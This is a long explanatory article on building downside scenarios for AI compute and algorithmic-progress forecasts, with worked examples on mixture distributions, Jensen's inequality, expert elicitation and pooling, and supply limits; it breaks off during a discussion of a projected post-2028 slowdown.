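# How forecasters build downside scenarios for AI compute and algorithmic progress

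## What an AI progress forecast contains and where pessimism enters

An AI progress forecast is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date, or of when they will first be able to do a certain thing. Many forecasts use two inputs. One is compute, the computing power developers use to build and run AI. The other is algorithmic progress, the reduction over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance. A downside scenario is a forecast in which one or both advance more slowly than in the forecaster's central estimate.

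"Downside" here means slower progress, not greater harm, and some readers would welcome it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, treats fast algorithmic progress as the problem. Suppose a rule covers every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. As algorithms improve, dangerous models need less compute, so the government has to keep lowering the threshold. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model, rules of this kind would probably stop working. Slower algorithmic progress would let regulators keep the same threshold for longer.

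Investors have the opposite worry. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the inputs to AI, estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that capital spending on AI was close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, and said that its rapid growth was not guaranteed to continue afterwards. A very large data centre takes about two years to build, so its owners commit the money well before they know the demand. Safety planners have a third use for slow scenarios: to see how much time institutions would have to prepare. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise officials to treat AI forecasts as defence planners treat military contingencies. Those planners prepare for whatever is plausible and consequential without first agreeing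 on how likely it is.

### From spending to a date

A compute-based forecast is a chain of multiplications with a rule at the end. The first part of the chain gives the compute of a training run, the process that produces a new model:

training compute = spending on chips × chip performance per dollar × length of training

The result is a number of FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as one addition or multiplication. In mid-2026 the largest training run on Epoch AI's list was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. (The formula takes chips to run at a constant share of their rated speed. In practice that share seems to rise a little each year.)

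Growth rates multiply in the same way. Epoch AI split the growth of training compute since 2018 into faster chips (1.41 times a year), more chips (1.69 times) and longer training (1.53 times), which multiply to about 3.6 times a year. A direct fit to the training-compute data gives 4.2 times a year. The two estimates differ because the records for many models lack data on at least one of the three factors.

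Forecasters next account for better algorithms. A developer whose new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute is as well off as one with ten times the chips and the old method. Forecasters therefore multiply physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year and call the product effective compute. With a tenfold gain, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 10²⁷. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, multiplies annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, which means effective compute grows 11.25 times a year.

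To forecast something a reader can observe, forecasters need a rule that converts effective compute into a capability, a date, a cost or a count of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides a simple one by placing models on a common capability scale and relating their scores to training compute. In its central estimate, a model's score is 0.168 times the natural logarithm of its training FLOP, plus a term for algorithmic quality that rises by 0.297 a year.

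Those two numbers are enough for a simple forecast. If training compute grows fivefold each year, it adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 points, and algorithms add 0.30, for a total of 0.57 points a year. A milestone two points away would then take about 3.5 years to reach. If compute grows only 2.5-fold each year, the annual gain drops to 0.45 points and the milestone takes about 4.4 years. The delay is under a year because the calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same pace. If researchers need growing compute to discover or exploit better algorithms, the true delay is longer.

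The last step is different when the forecast is a count, such as how many models a rule will cover in 2028. The forecaster projects the compute of many training runs and counts those above the threshold. These projections use physical compute because laws of this type set their thresholds in operations, with no adjustment for efficiency.

### Units and growth rates in late 2026

Forecasters state growth as a yearly factor, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or as a doubling time. An OOM is a factor of ten, so growth of 0.4 OOMs a year is 10^0.4, or about 2.5 times a year. A quantity growing at that rate doubles about every nine months. OOMs are convenient because forecasters can combine them by adding rather than multiplying.

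Forecasters also need a common unit for chips, because chip models differ in speed. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The conversion uses rated speeds, and real performance can differ.

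The table gives growth rates as of late 2026, all from Epoch AI publications. *Trends in AI* (2026), as updated on 5 November, gives the rates for chip sales, training runs and performance per dollar. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI's growth, and the May newsletter on frontier labs gives the rate for the world's stock. The rate for algorithms is Anson Ho's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026).

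| Quantity | Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months |
| World stock of AI compute, in 2025 | about 3× | 0.5 | 8 months |
| OpenAI's compute, in 2024 and 2025 | about 4× | 0.6 | 6 months |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 0.7 | 5.2 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 0.17 | 1.7 years |
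| Algorithmic efficiency, best guess | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) | 3.6 months |

The first row already includes a slowdown. Sales of computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some sign that growth slowed further within the later period, but the change is not statistically significant and may only be a lull before the sales figures include Nvidia's next generation of chips. The latest part of the training-compute trend is based on little data because companies have published little about their largest models since early 2025.

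Algorithmic progress has by far the widest range. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the guess might change from one day to the next. With a range this wide, whether a forecast counts as pessimistic depends on which estimate it is compared with. If training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 10, effective compute grows by a factor of 50. If algorithmic efficiency grows only by a factor of 2, the bottom of Ho's interval, effective compute grows by a factor of 10, which is the rate Genewein and colleagues use as their working estimate. They call it conservative, but a reader who took it for a middle estimate would be starting from a downside scenario on Ho's numbers.

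### The world's chips, one company's share and a single training run

Much confusion about slowdowns comes from treating "compute" as one quantity, when a training run uses only some of a company's chips and a company uses only some of the world's. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running. OpenAI used about 1.7 million. The five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half of the world's supply. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* estimated that one frontier training run used about 2.5% of installed capacity while it lasted.

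These gaps let the smaller quantities outgrow the larger ones for a while. In a deliberately naive illustration from Epoch AI's newsletter on frontier labs, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own stock every year, while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Some months later they would need more chips than exist. So a forecaster who extends a leading company's growth for a decade assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the whole chip industry speeds up to match it.

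*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario project, avoids this by working from the top down. Its *Compute Forecast* first projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, then assigns 15 to 20% of it to each of the two or three largest developers.

Growth in training compute can also slow for reasons unrelated to chip supply. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model. This happened in 2025, even though OpenAI's total compute quadrupled that year. Training runs have also been getting longer by about 1.4 times a year, but Epoch AI calculates that extending a run beyond roughly nine months isn't worthwhile, a limit that frontier systems would reach around 2027. If developers did nothing to compensate,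 training compute would then grow more slowly even if chip factories ran at full speed.

If chip sales levelled off, the world's stock of chips would still grow for years, and a rich company could keep expanding its own stock by outbidding others. A scenario in which "compute slows" is therefore unclear unless its author specifies whose compute is meant and whether growth slows in the total stock or in the yearly additions.

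### Ranges, percentiles and simulation

So far every input has been a single number. Most serious forecasts instead use an input distribution, which is a range of values with a probability for each part of the range. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists every input to its estimate of OpenAI's compute, which makes that estimate a good example.

OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Converting this to a number of chips requires estimates of several uncertain quantities, including the delay between a chip's sale and its first use. Epoch AI gives that delay a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median delay is 3 months and the range is mostly 1.5 to 6 months, so a delay of half the median is about as likely as one of twice the median. This symmetry between halving and doubling also makes lognormal distributions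 suitable for growth factors, and they never produce a negative number.

The model then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats the process thousands of times. If 10,000 results are sorted from smallest to largest, the 500th is the 5th percentile, meaning that the quantity has a 5% probability of falling below it. For OpenAI, the 5th percentile is 1.25 million H100e, the 50th (the median) is 1.74 million, and the 95th is 2.19 million. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is the 90% confidence interval. Strictly, an interval that expresses someone's belief is called a credible interval, and "confidence interval" is reserved for statistical estimates from data. Forecasters use the terms loosely, and many of the ranges in this field combine data and guesswork.

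One input to this model is a mixture distribution, which combines two distributions weighted by their probabilities. Epoch AI thinks it 90% likely that OpenAI's power figure covers only the computing equipment, and 10% likely that it covers the whole building, including cooling, in which case the equipment draws less by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. The less likely case barely affects the median of the resulting correction factor, which is 0.99, or almost no correction, but it lowers the 5th percentile to 0.73.

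### Four ways to make a forecast pessimistic

The simplest method is to replace an input with a lower one. Genewein and colleagues do this for a reader who doubts that investment can keep growing 2.5 times a year. They drop that factor and keep the other two, and the cost of a fixed AI workload still falls by a factor of at least 4 each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Anyone can follow the change and dispute it. But the method doesn't give the probability of the lower value, so a reader cannot tell a one-in-three case from a one-in-fifty case.

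A forecaster who wants that probability can mix in an adverse event, as in the OpenAI model. For example, the forecast could give an 80% chance that the trend in chip sales continues and a 20% chance that growth stalls. *AI in 2030* lists the most likely causes of a stall, including a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. The 20% is hard to set because the AI boom has happened only once, so there is no record of how often such booms stall. It is therefore a judgmental probability, which a person or group chooses instead of calculating from data.

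Named scenarios use a story to connect several inputs. In one scenario that follows from Epoch AI's newsletter, the leading companies run out of room to increase their share of the world's compute around 2029, after which their compute grows no faster than the world's. Spending, chip supply and the size of training runs all change together, as they would in reality, whereas a simulation that draws each input independently would rarely produce this combination. A scenario can be useful without a probability. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official can learn little from a 20% probability alone about whether any action would change the outcome, and they ask for forecasts that are conditional on choices. But readers tend to supply their own probability when an author leaves it out.

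The last method is to adjust the model's output by judgment, which can account for considerations that none of the inputs represent. Genewein and colleagues do this when they round their annual growth factor from 11.25 down to 10. Because the change compounds, it removes more than two-thirds of the projected growth over ten years. This method is the hardest of the four to check, since nobody else can see which concern the adjustment reflects. It also risks double counting, because a forecaster who has already lowered the investment figure for fear of a crash may push back the final date for the same reason.

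## A worked example: adverse events, nonlinear models and the shape of the tail

Suppose a milestone needs 5 OOMs more effective compute than today's best systems have, a factor of 100,000. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) Physical compute grows by 0.40 OOMs a year, about as fast as sales of AI computing power have grown since 2024. Algorithmic efficiency grows by 0.45 OOMs a year, or 2.8-fold, which is toward the low end of Anson Ho's range. The two rates add up to 0.85, so the whole model is one division:

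wait = 5 ÷ 0.85 = 5.9 years

The forecaster now adds an adverse event, such as a collapse in AI investment that also leaves researchers short of chips for experiments. It starts immediately, lasts indefinitely, and cuts compute growth to 0.10 OOMs a year and algorithmic progress to 0.20. Total growth falls to 0.30, and the wait lengthens to 16.7 years. The forecaster gives this a 20% chance.

### Putting the event inside the model

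Banks had a similar problem in the 1990s. They ran stress tests, which estimate what a market crash or other shock would do to a portfolio, separately from their everyday risk models, and they gave the shocks no probabilities. In a Federal Reserve paper, *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing*, Berkowitz (1999) objected that managers could not act on the results, since a scenario that bankrupts the company may be too unlikely to matter. Berkowitz proposed a mixture distribution that uses the stress scenario with probability α and the ordinary distribution with probability 1 − α, where α can be purely subjective. Several scenarios can be added the same way, each with its own α.

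Someone then has to choose a value for α. Berkowitz saw this as useful discipline, and pointed out that a bank can check a single combined forecast against later results. AI forecasters have only one boom to draw on, so they benefit less from this kind of checking.

With α at 20%, a thousand draws give about 800 waits of 5.9 years and 200 of 16.7 years. The median is still 5.9 years, as it would be if the event were impossible, but the mean rises to 8.0 years (0.8 × 5.88 + 0.2 × 16.67).

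Averaging the growth rates first and running the model once underestimates the mean time by more than a year. The average rate is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.74 OOMs a year, which gives 5 ÷ 0.74 = 6.8 years.

### Why the average growth rate gives the wrong answer

The shortcut fails because the wait doesn't change in proportion to growth. A fall in growth from 0.85 to 0.75 lengthens the wait by 0.8 years, while an equal fall from 0.40 to 0.30 lengthens it by 4.2 years. The slow case therefore raises the mean wait by more than its effect on average growth would suggest.

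On a graph of the wait against the growth rate, the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. This shape is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on the curve lies above it. One such line runs from the slow case (0.30, 16.7 years) to the ordinary case (0.85, 5.9 years). At the average growth rate of 0.74, the line is at 8.0 years, which is the mean wait, while the curve is at 6.8 years.

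Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906, is the general rule. For any convex function f and uncertain input x,

mean of f(x) ≥ f(mean of x)

In *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta*, Savage (2026) calls ignoring this the "Flaw of Averages" and blames it for projects that finish late and over budget.

The size of the error depends on which quantity is being forecast. Over five years, the average gain is 3.7 OOMs whether the forecaster averages the growth rates or the outcomes, because the gain is proportional to growth. Effective compute itself is 10 raised to the power of that gain, which is another convex function. Its mean after five years is about 14,200 times today's level, whereas using the average growth rate gives only 5,000. Nearly all of the 14,200 comes from the ordinary case, so turning the slowdown into a complete halt would barely change the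 mean, which makes it a poor measure of how bad the slow case is.

### How likely, how soon and how long

If the probability of the event drops to 5%, the mean wait falls to 6.4 years and the 90th percentile falls from 16.7 years to 5.9. A forecaster who publishes the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles would report 5.9 for all three. Readers couldn't tell that the forecaster saw a 1-in-20 chance of a wait almost three times as long.

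The 90th percentile also changes abruptly. If the event has a 9% probability, the 90th percentile is 5.9 years; at 11%, it is 16.7 years. The mean moves only from 6.9 to 7.1 years. Nobody can reliably tell a 9% chance of an investment collapse from an 11% chance, so a 90th percentile near such a jump means little. Forecasters can more safely publish the probability of reaching the milestone within, say, ten years, which is 91% in the first case and 89% in the second.

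The total time also depends on when the slowdown starts and how long it lasts. If it begins after three years, the field has already gained 2.55 OOMs, and the other 2.45 take 8.2 years at the slow rate, for a total of 11.2 years. Each further year of normal growth before the slowdown shortens the total by 1.8 years. If the slowdown instead starts at once but ends after three years, the total is 7.8 years. A forecaster who gives a probability for "a slowdown" without a start date and a duration has left out much of the forecast.

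| Adverse event | Median wait | Mean wait | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 years | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 20% likely, immediate and permanent | 5.9 | 8.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 5% likely, immediate and permanent | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 16.7 |
| 20% likely, begins after three years | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 20% likely, immediate, lasts three years | 5.9 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

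Berkowitz describes a version in which the probability α rises and falls with recent data. An AI forecaster could raise it after a quarter of weak chip sales, for instance.

### From single numbers to distributions

The example still allows only two growth rates, and the forecaster is in effect certain of each. People often use the Drake equation with the same kind of certainty. It estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form and the fraction of habitable planets where life begins. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argued that putting in one number for each factor, as people usually do, implicitly claims complete certainty about all of them, and that this false certainty is why it seems so puzzling that nobody has found any aliens.

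"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" begins with a toy model in which nine factors are multiplied to give the chance of intelligent life arising at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor takes its middle value of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 inhabited systems, and the chance that it had none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When a simulation draws each factor at random from its range, 21% of galaxies are empty, although the expected number of inhabited systems is still 100. This happens because several factors are sometimes low at once, which makes their product tiny.

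Sandberg and colleagues used distributions meant to reflect current science and got a mean of 27 million civilisations and a median of 0.32. They put the probability that humanity is alone in the galaxy at 52%, before taking into account that nobody has detected another civilisation.

That figure depends heavily on the judgment that the rate at which life begins follows a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. With that distribution, there is a 41% chance that humanity is alone even if every other factor takes the most optimistic value in the literature. The growth rates of AI inputs are uncertain only by a factor of several, so the choice of distribution changes AI forecasts far less. But the forecaster's choice of width and shape still largely determines how likely the extreme cases are.

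### Two distributions with the same middle and different tails

Leaving aside the adverse event, suppose the forecaster gives only a median of 0.85 OOMs a year for total growth and a 10th percentile of 0.53. A normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, fits both numbers if its standard deviation is 0.25. A lognormal distribution can fit them too. Both distributions give a wait of 9.4 years in the 1-in-10 slow case, but they differ for even slower cases.

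| Slow case | Wait if growth is normal | Wait if growth is lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (median) | 5.9 years | 5.9 years |
| 1 in 10 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 1 in 20 | 11.4 | 10.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 18.6 | 13.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 64 | 18.4 |

Each standard deviation further into the lower tail subtracts 0.25 OOMs a year from growth in the normal distribution, but about 31% of the remaining growth in this lognormal distribution, so lognormal growth never reaches zero. The normal curve reaches zero 3.4 standard deviations below the median, and about one draw in 3,000 is negative.

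Forecasters can't tell from the data which curve is right, because the two differ mainly in cases rarer than 1 in 20. They often use whichever curve is the default in their software. The choice hardly affects a median forecast, but it makes a difference of almost five years for a plan that has to hold up in the 1-in-100 case.

A spread in ordinary growth also softens some of the sharp results from the two-rate example. Suppose ordinary growth follows the normal distribution above, and the adverse event again fixes growth at 0.30. If the event is 20% likely, the median wait is now 6.5 years instead of 5.9. If it is 5% likely, the 90th percentile rises from 9.4 to 11.2 years. The event now affects both figures, but someone who saw only those figures might mistake its effect for a slightly wider bell curve.

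### When the mean wait is infinite

The normal distribution also has no usable mean wait, for a reason that is easier to see with a flat distribution. Suppose growth is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.7 OOMs a year, so that the median is again 0.85. Growth between 0.1 and 1 has a probability of 53% and gives waits of 5 to 50 years. Growth between 0.01 and 0.1 is a tenth as likely, but the waits are ten times as long. The next band down is a tenth as likely again, with waits of 500 to 5,000 years. Each band adds the same 6.8 years to the mean, and the bands continue without end toward zero growth, so the mean is infinite.

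Percentiles don't have this problem, because each depends on a single point in the distribution. The 90th percentile wait is 5 ÷ 0.17, or 29 years, and the 99th is 294 years. They stay the same however long the rarer waits become.

Daly, Hess and Train (2012), in *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models*, proved the general result for transport economics, where researchers divide by an uncertain sensitivity to cost to estimate how much travellers would pay to save time. If the probability density of the divisor x (the height of its distribution's curve) is above zero at x = 0, the mean of 1/x is not finite. The lognormal distribution avoids this because its density falls to zero faster than any power of x as x approaches zero. In the AI example, the lognormal gives a mean wait of 6.3 years.

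A simulation can easily hide an infinite mean, since a finite number of draws almost always has a finite average. Daly and colleagues ran ten simulations of ten million draws each with a flat distribution that starts at zero. The simulated means averaged 60, with a standard deviation of 14 between runs, although the true mean was infinite. With a triangular distribution, which gives a finite mean, the standard deviation between runs was only 0.01. Most analysts run a simulation once, so they would not see how much the mean varies between runs.

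The error would be even harder to catch with the normal distribution in the AI example, because its density at zero is so low that each tenfold step closer to zero adds only about three weeks to the mean wait. Negative draws cause a separate error. Growth of −0.05 gives a wait of −100 years, which pulls the average down even though the milestone would never arrive.

Forecasters can avoid these problems by publishing percentiles, or the probability of reaching the milestone by a given year. They can also set a minimum growth rate, although Daly and colleagues warn that such bounds might look arbitrary. Choosing a lognormal makes the mean finite by assuming that progress never stops completely. A forecaster who thinks a war or a ban could end progress permanently shouldn't assume this just to get a finite mean. It would be better to give a permanent halt its own probability and not report a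 mean.

### Whether the inputs slow down together

Most forecasts give compute and algorithms separate distributions, so the forecaster also has to decide how the two are related. Suppose both are normal, with means of 0.40 and 0.45 OOMs a year and standard deviations of 0.15. If they are independent, fast growth in one often offsets slow growth in the other, and the standard deviation of their total is the square root of 0.15² + 0.15², or 0.21. In the 1-in-10 slow case, total growth is 0.58 OOMs a year and the wait is 8.6 years.

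If the two inputs are perfectly correlated, their standard deviations add to 0.30. Growth in the 1-in-10 slow case is then 0.47, and the wait is 10.7 years. In the 1-in-100 case, the wait is 14 years if the inputs are independent and 33 if they are perfectly correlated. The median is 5.9 years either way, so a reader can't tell from it which assumption the forecaster made.

The original adverse event slowed compute and algorithmic progress at once, which made the two inputs correlated. We can replace it with two independent events, each 20% likely, one of which slows only compute and the other only algorithms. Each input keeps the same distribution, and average growth is still 0.74. But both inputs now slow in only 4% of cases, so the mean wait falls from 8.0 to 7.2 years and the 90th percentile from 16.7 to 9.1.

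Sandberg and colleagues treated their factors as uncorrelated in their main calculation. They then checked two possible sources of correlation, the spread of life between planets and the effects of gamma-ray bursts, and found that both changed the result only modestly. AI forecasters have less reason to assume independence, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms and there is evidence that compute and algorithmic progress move together.

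### Asking experts for a probability

The 20% in the example could come from elicitation, the structured questioning of a panel of experts. An expert can give a probability for a one-off event, such as a collapse in investment by 2030, or percentiles for a quantity, such as next year's growth in chip sales. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, suggest asking for upper and lower bounds in both cases. For a one-off event, they would use only the best estimate in the analysis. They ask for the bounds to make the expert think about how the estimate could be wrong, but admit that few tests have shown whether this works.

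The wording and order of questions can change the answers. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) reports asking people on training courses how likely it was that the number of Muslims in England and Wales exceeded 8 million, and how likely that it exceeded 2 million. Those who got the 8 million question first gave higher average probabilities to both. This is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number you hear. If an AI forecaster shows experts a central estimate of 5.9 years before asking about slow cases, their estimates for those cases will probably be too close to 5.9 years.

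In another of O'Hagan's experiments, people estimated probabilities for the number of medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. One group gave "less than 60" an average probability of 7.7%. Another group saw the same range split into two categories and gave them 10.4% in total. The sample was small, but the result fits earlier research. It suggests that experts who see wars, chip shortages and financial crashes listed separately will assign more total probability to a slowdown than experts who see one line for "any major disruption".

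Small probabilities are particularly hard to judge. When O'Hagan asked people for a taxi journey time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, the average answer was about 90 minutes. The average was also about 90 minutes when he asked instead for a time they were "almost sure" not to exceed. An expert may therefore give the same number for the 1-in-20 and 1-in-100 slow cases, although in the AI example these cases can be years apart. Experts' ranges also tend to be too narrow. In some studies, their 95% intervals contained the true value only about 65% of the time.

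Hanea and colleagues compare three established procedures for dealing with such biases. In Cooke's method, experts work separately and answer test questions whose answers the organisers know. Experts who do better on the test get more weight. In SHELF, experts discuss the question and try to agree on one distribution. In IDEA, they also discuss it, but the organisers combine their answers mathematically. Current advice for all three is to use between four and ten experts. Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to show which works best.

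### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose five forecasters use the two-rate example. Four give the immediate, permanent slowdown a probability of 5%, and the fifth gives it 40%.

One way to combine the five forecasts is to average their whole distributions. The probability of the slowdown is then (4 × 5% + 40%) ÷ 5, or 12%, and the 90th percentile of the combined forecast is 16.7 years. Another way is to average their percentiles. Four forecasters have a 90th percentile of 5.9 years and the fifth has 16.7, which gives an average of 8.0, a wait that none of the five thinks is possible. This method gives the full 16.7-year wait a probability of only 5%, so it loses most of the effect of the fifth forecaster's higher estimate.

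Both methods give the same mean, 7.2 years, and Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, explain that this is always so. They also explain that averaged percentiles never give a larger variance than averaged distributions. Taking the median expert's percentile can go further still. In the example it gives a 90th percentile of 5.9 years, as if the fifth forecaster had never taken part. (Epoch AI's timeline model offers a real case of pooled percentiles.)

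Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* ("quantile" is a more general word for percentile), tested both methods on 49 studies in which 530 experts had answered questions with known answers. A statistical test checked whether each method's combined ranges contained the true answers about as often as they should. At the usual 5% threshold, averaged percentiles failed in 28 of the 49 studies, and averaged distributions failed in only 2. This is probably because averaging percentiles gives an interval only as wide as the experts' average interval, however much the experts disagree.

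Some evidence favors averaging percentiles. Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, argue that the narrower forecast this produces can be better, even when averaged distributions are already overconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, cites a 2017 study by Busetti in which averaged percentiles did better when the individual forecasts had large biases. Averaging the distributions of well-calibrated experts also makes the result too wide, unless the experts all agree.

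Howerton and colleagues suggest choosing a method according to why the experts disagree. If they are describing different possible futures, the combined forecast should keep the disagreement. If they are making noisy estimates of the same thing, it makes sense to average out the noise. By this rule, averaging whole distributions is the right method when forecasters disagree about whether AI investment will collapse. Averaging percentiles is easier to defend for the current rate of algorithmic progress, which everyone is trying to measure from much the same data. Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow, which is another reason to keep the disagreement when the slow tail matters.

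Averaging whole distributions requires a distribution from each expert. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), a paper on cybersecurity risk, asks each expert for only a median and a 90th percentile, fits a curve to the two numbers, and averages the curves. This preserves the disagreement between experts. But the shape of each curve beyond the 90th percentile depends on the type of curve the analyst chose. Two types, such as the normal and the lognormal, can fit the same answers and imply very different extremes.

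## Slower growth in AI chips, power and finance

The last example simply assumed its slow growth rates. Compute forecasters usually derive them from something that could run short, such as factory capacity, electricity or investors' money. In an early scenario, published in *Projecting Compute Trends in Machine Learning* (2022), Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla of Epoch AI did not specify what would cause a slowdown and treated its date as uncertain. Until about 2010, the compute of notable training runs had doubled about every 20 months, in line with Moore's law, the long-run pace at which chips improve. Since then it had doubled roughly every six months. They assumed that the fast trend would end between 2030 and 2040 and that growth would then return to the earlier rate.

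The fast trend adds 0.60 orders of magnitude a year and the slow one 0.18, so each extra year of fast growth makes every later training run about 2.6 times larger. By 2040, training runs are about 16,000 times larger if fast growth ends at the latest date in the range rather than the earliest. The fast trend had not visibly ended by late 2026, so it is too early to check the range against what happened.

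### The lowest of several limits

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined four limits that could slow the growth of training runs: electrical power, chip production, training data and latency. Latency is a limit because some training steps must happen in sequence, and each takes a minimum time however many chips share the work. The study concluded that a training run of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is roughly 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Power and chips were the tightest limits, but the estimates for all four were very uncertain. The range for power alone was 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ FLOP.

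Using the lowest average limit as the forecast gives too high a number, because companies can build only as much as the scarcest input allows, and which input is scarcest can vary. Suppose the power supply will allow either 100 or 300 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres, with equal chances, and the chip supply either 150 or 350 GW, also with equal chances. The average limit is 200 GW for power and 250 GW for chips, so this method would forecast 200 GW. If the two limits are independent, the four equally likely combinations allow 100, 100, 150 and 300 GW, an average of about 163 GW.

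The average falls because plenty of one input can't make up for a shortage of the other. In general, the mean of the minimum is never above the minimum of the means, which is Jensen's inequality for a concave function. Each additional limit makes the problem worse. With four independent limits, each with an even chance of falling below 200 GW, the chance that at least one does is 94%. Correlation helps here, unlike in the earlier example with compute and algorithms. If power and chips are always scarce together or plentiful together, the average goes back up to 200 GW.

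A forecaster can also overlook a limit on growth. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* suggests skilled labour as a possible example. The 1.2 GW data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, has a workforce of over 5,000. Simple linear scaling gives 417,000 people for 100 GW. For comparison, the United States has about 800,000 electricians.

The tightest limit can also change within a couple of years. According to 李's *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in October 2026 that substrates (the boards that chips sit on) and memory were more serious constraints than power. Developers who can't get a grid connection can install gas turbines or fuel cells on site, but they have no similar way around a memory shortage.

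### Longer waits for larger projects

Even if nothing runs out, bigger projects take longer, and Epoch AI used this in 2025 to argue for a slowdown. In its argument, investors don't know how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they prefer to fund perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next one. The pace of these rounds is set by the lead time, which is the time between planning a new model and releasing it.

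Lead time hardly matters at small scales, because a developer can rent chips within days. A developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips has to build a data center for them, and still larger scales require new power plants and chip factories.

| What the next step requires | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
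| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI interprets this as a delay of about one year for every tenfold increase, or order of magnitude (OOM). In mid-2025 OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would pass $1 trillion around 2030. That is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 OOMs, so adding one year per OOM just once would move the date only to about 2032. Epoch AI estimates about 2035 because the delays accumulate: each round of investment can't start until after the one before it, and each takes longer than the last. Growth would then average about 1.5-fold a year over the decade, instead of 2.2-fold.

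The size of the effect is a rough guess. Near the end, the essay says lead times might increase by 8 months per tenfold step instead of a year, or by only 4. Some companies also build much faster than the table suggests. xAI, for example, finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Investors also would not have to wait for each round's results if they had good benchmarks of economic value or enough confidence.

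Epoch AI did not expect growth in training compute to slow immediately, because companies can devote a larger share of their compute to training runs. The essay allowed for one or two more years of fivefold annual growth, until 2026 or 2027. Training runs would also reach their maximum worthwhile length around then. So far the slowdown hasn't appeared in OpenAI's chip count, which roughly quadrupled in 2025.

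### When budgets stop growing

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025), a writer on the forum LessWrong, projects a sharper slowdown from cost alone. Nesov compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which had about 24,000 chips, with the one planned for Abilene in 2026, which would have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips. Raw computing power rises about 160-fold in four years, or by a factor of 3.55 a year. Better chips account for a factor of about 1.4 a year, and larger budgets for the rest.

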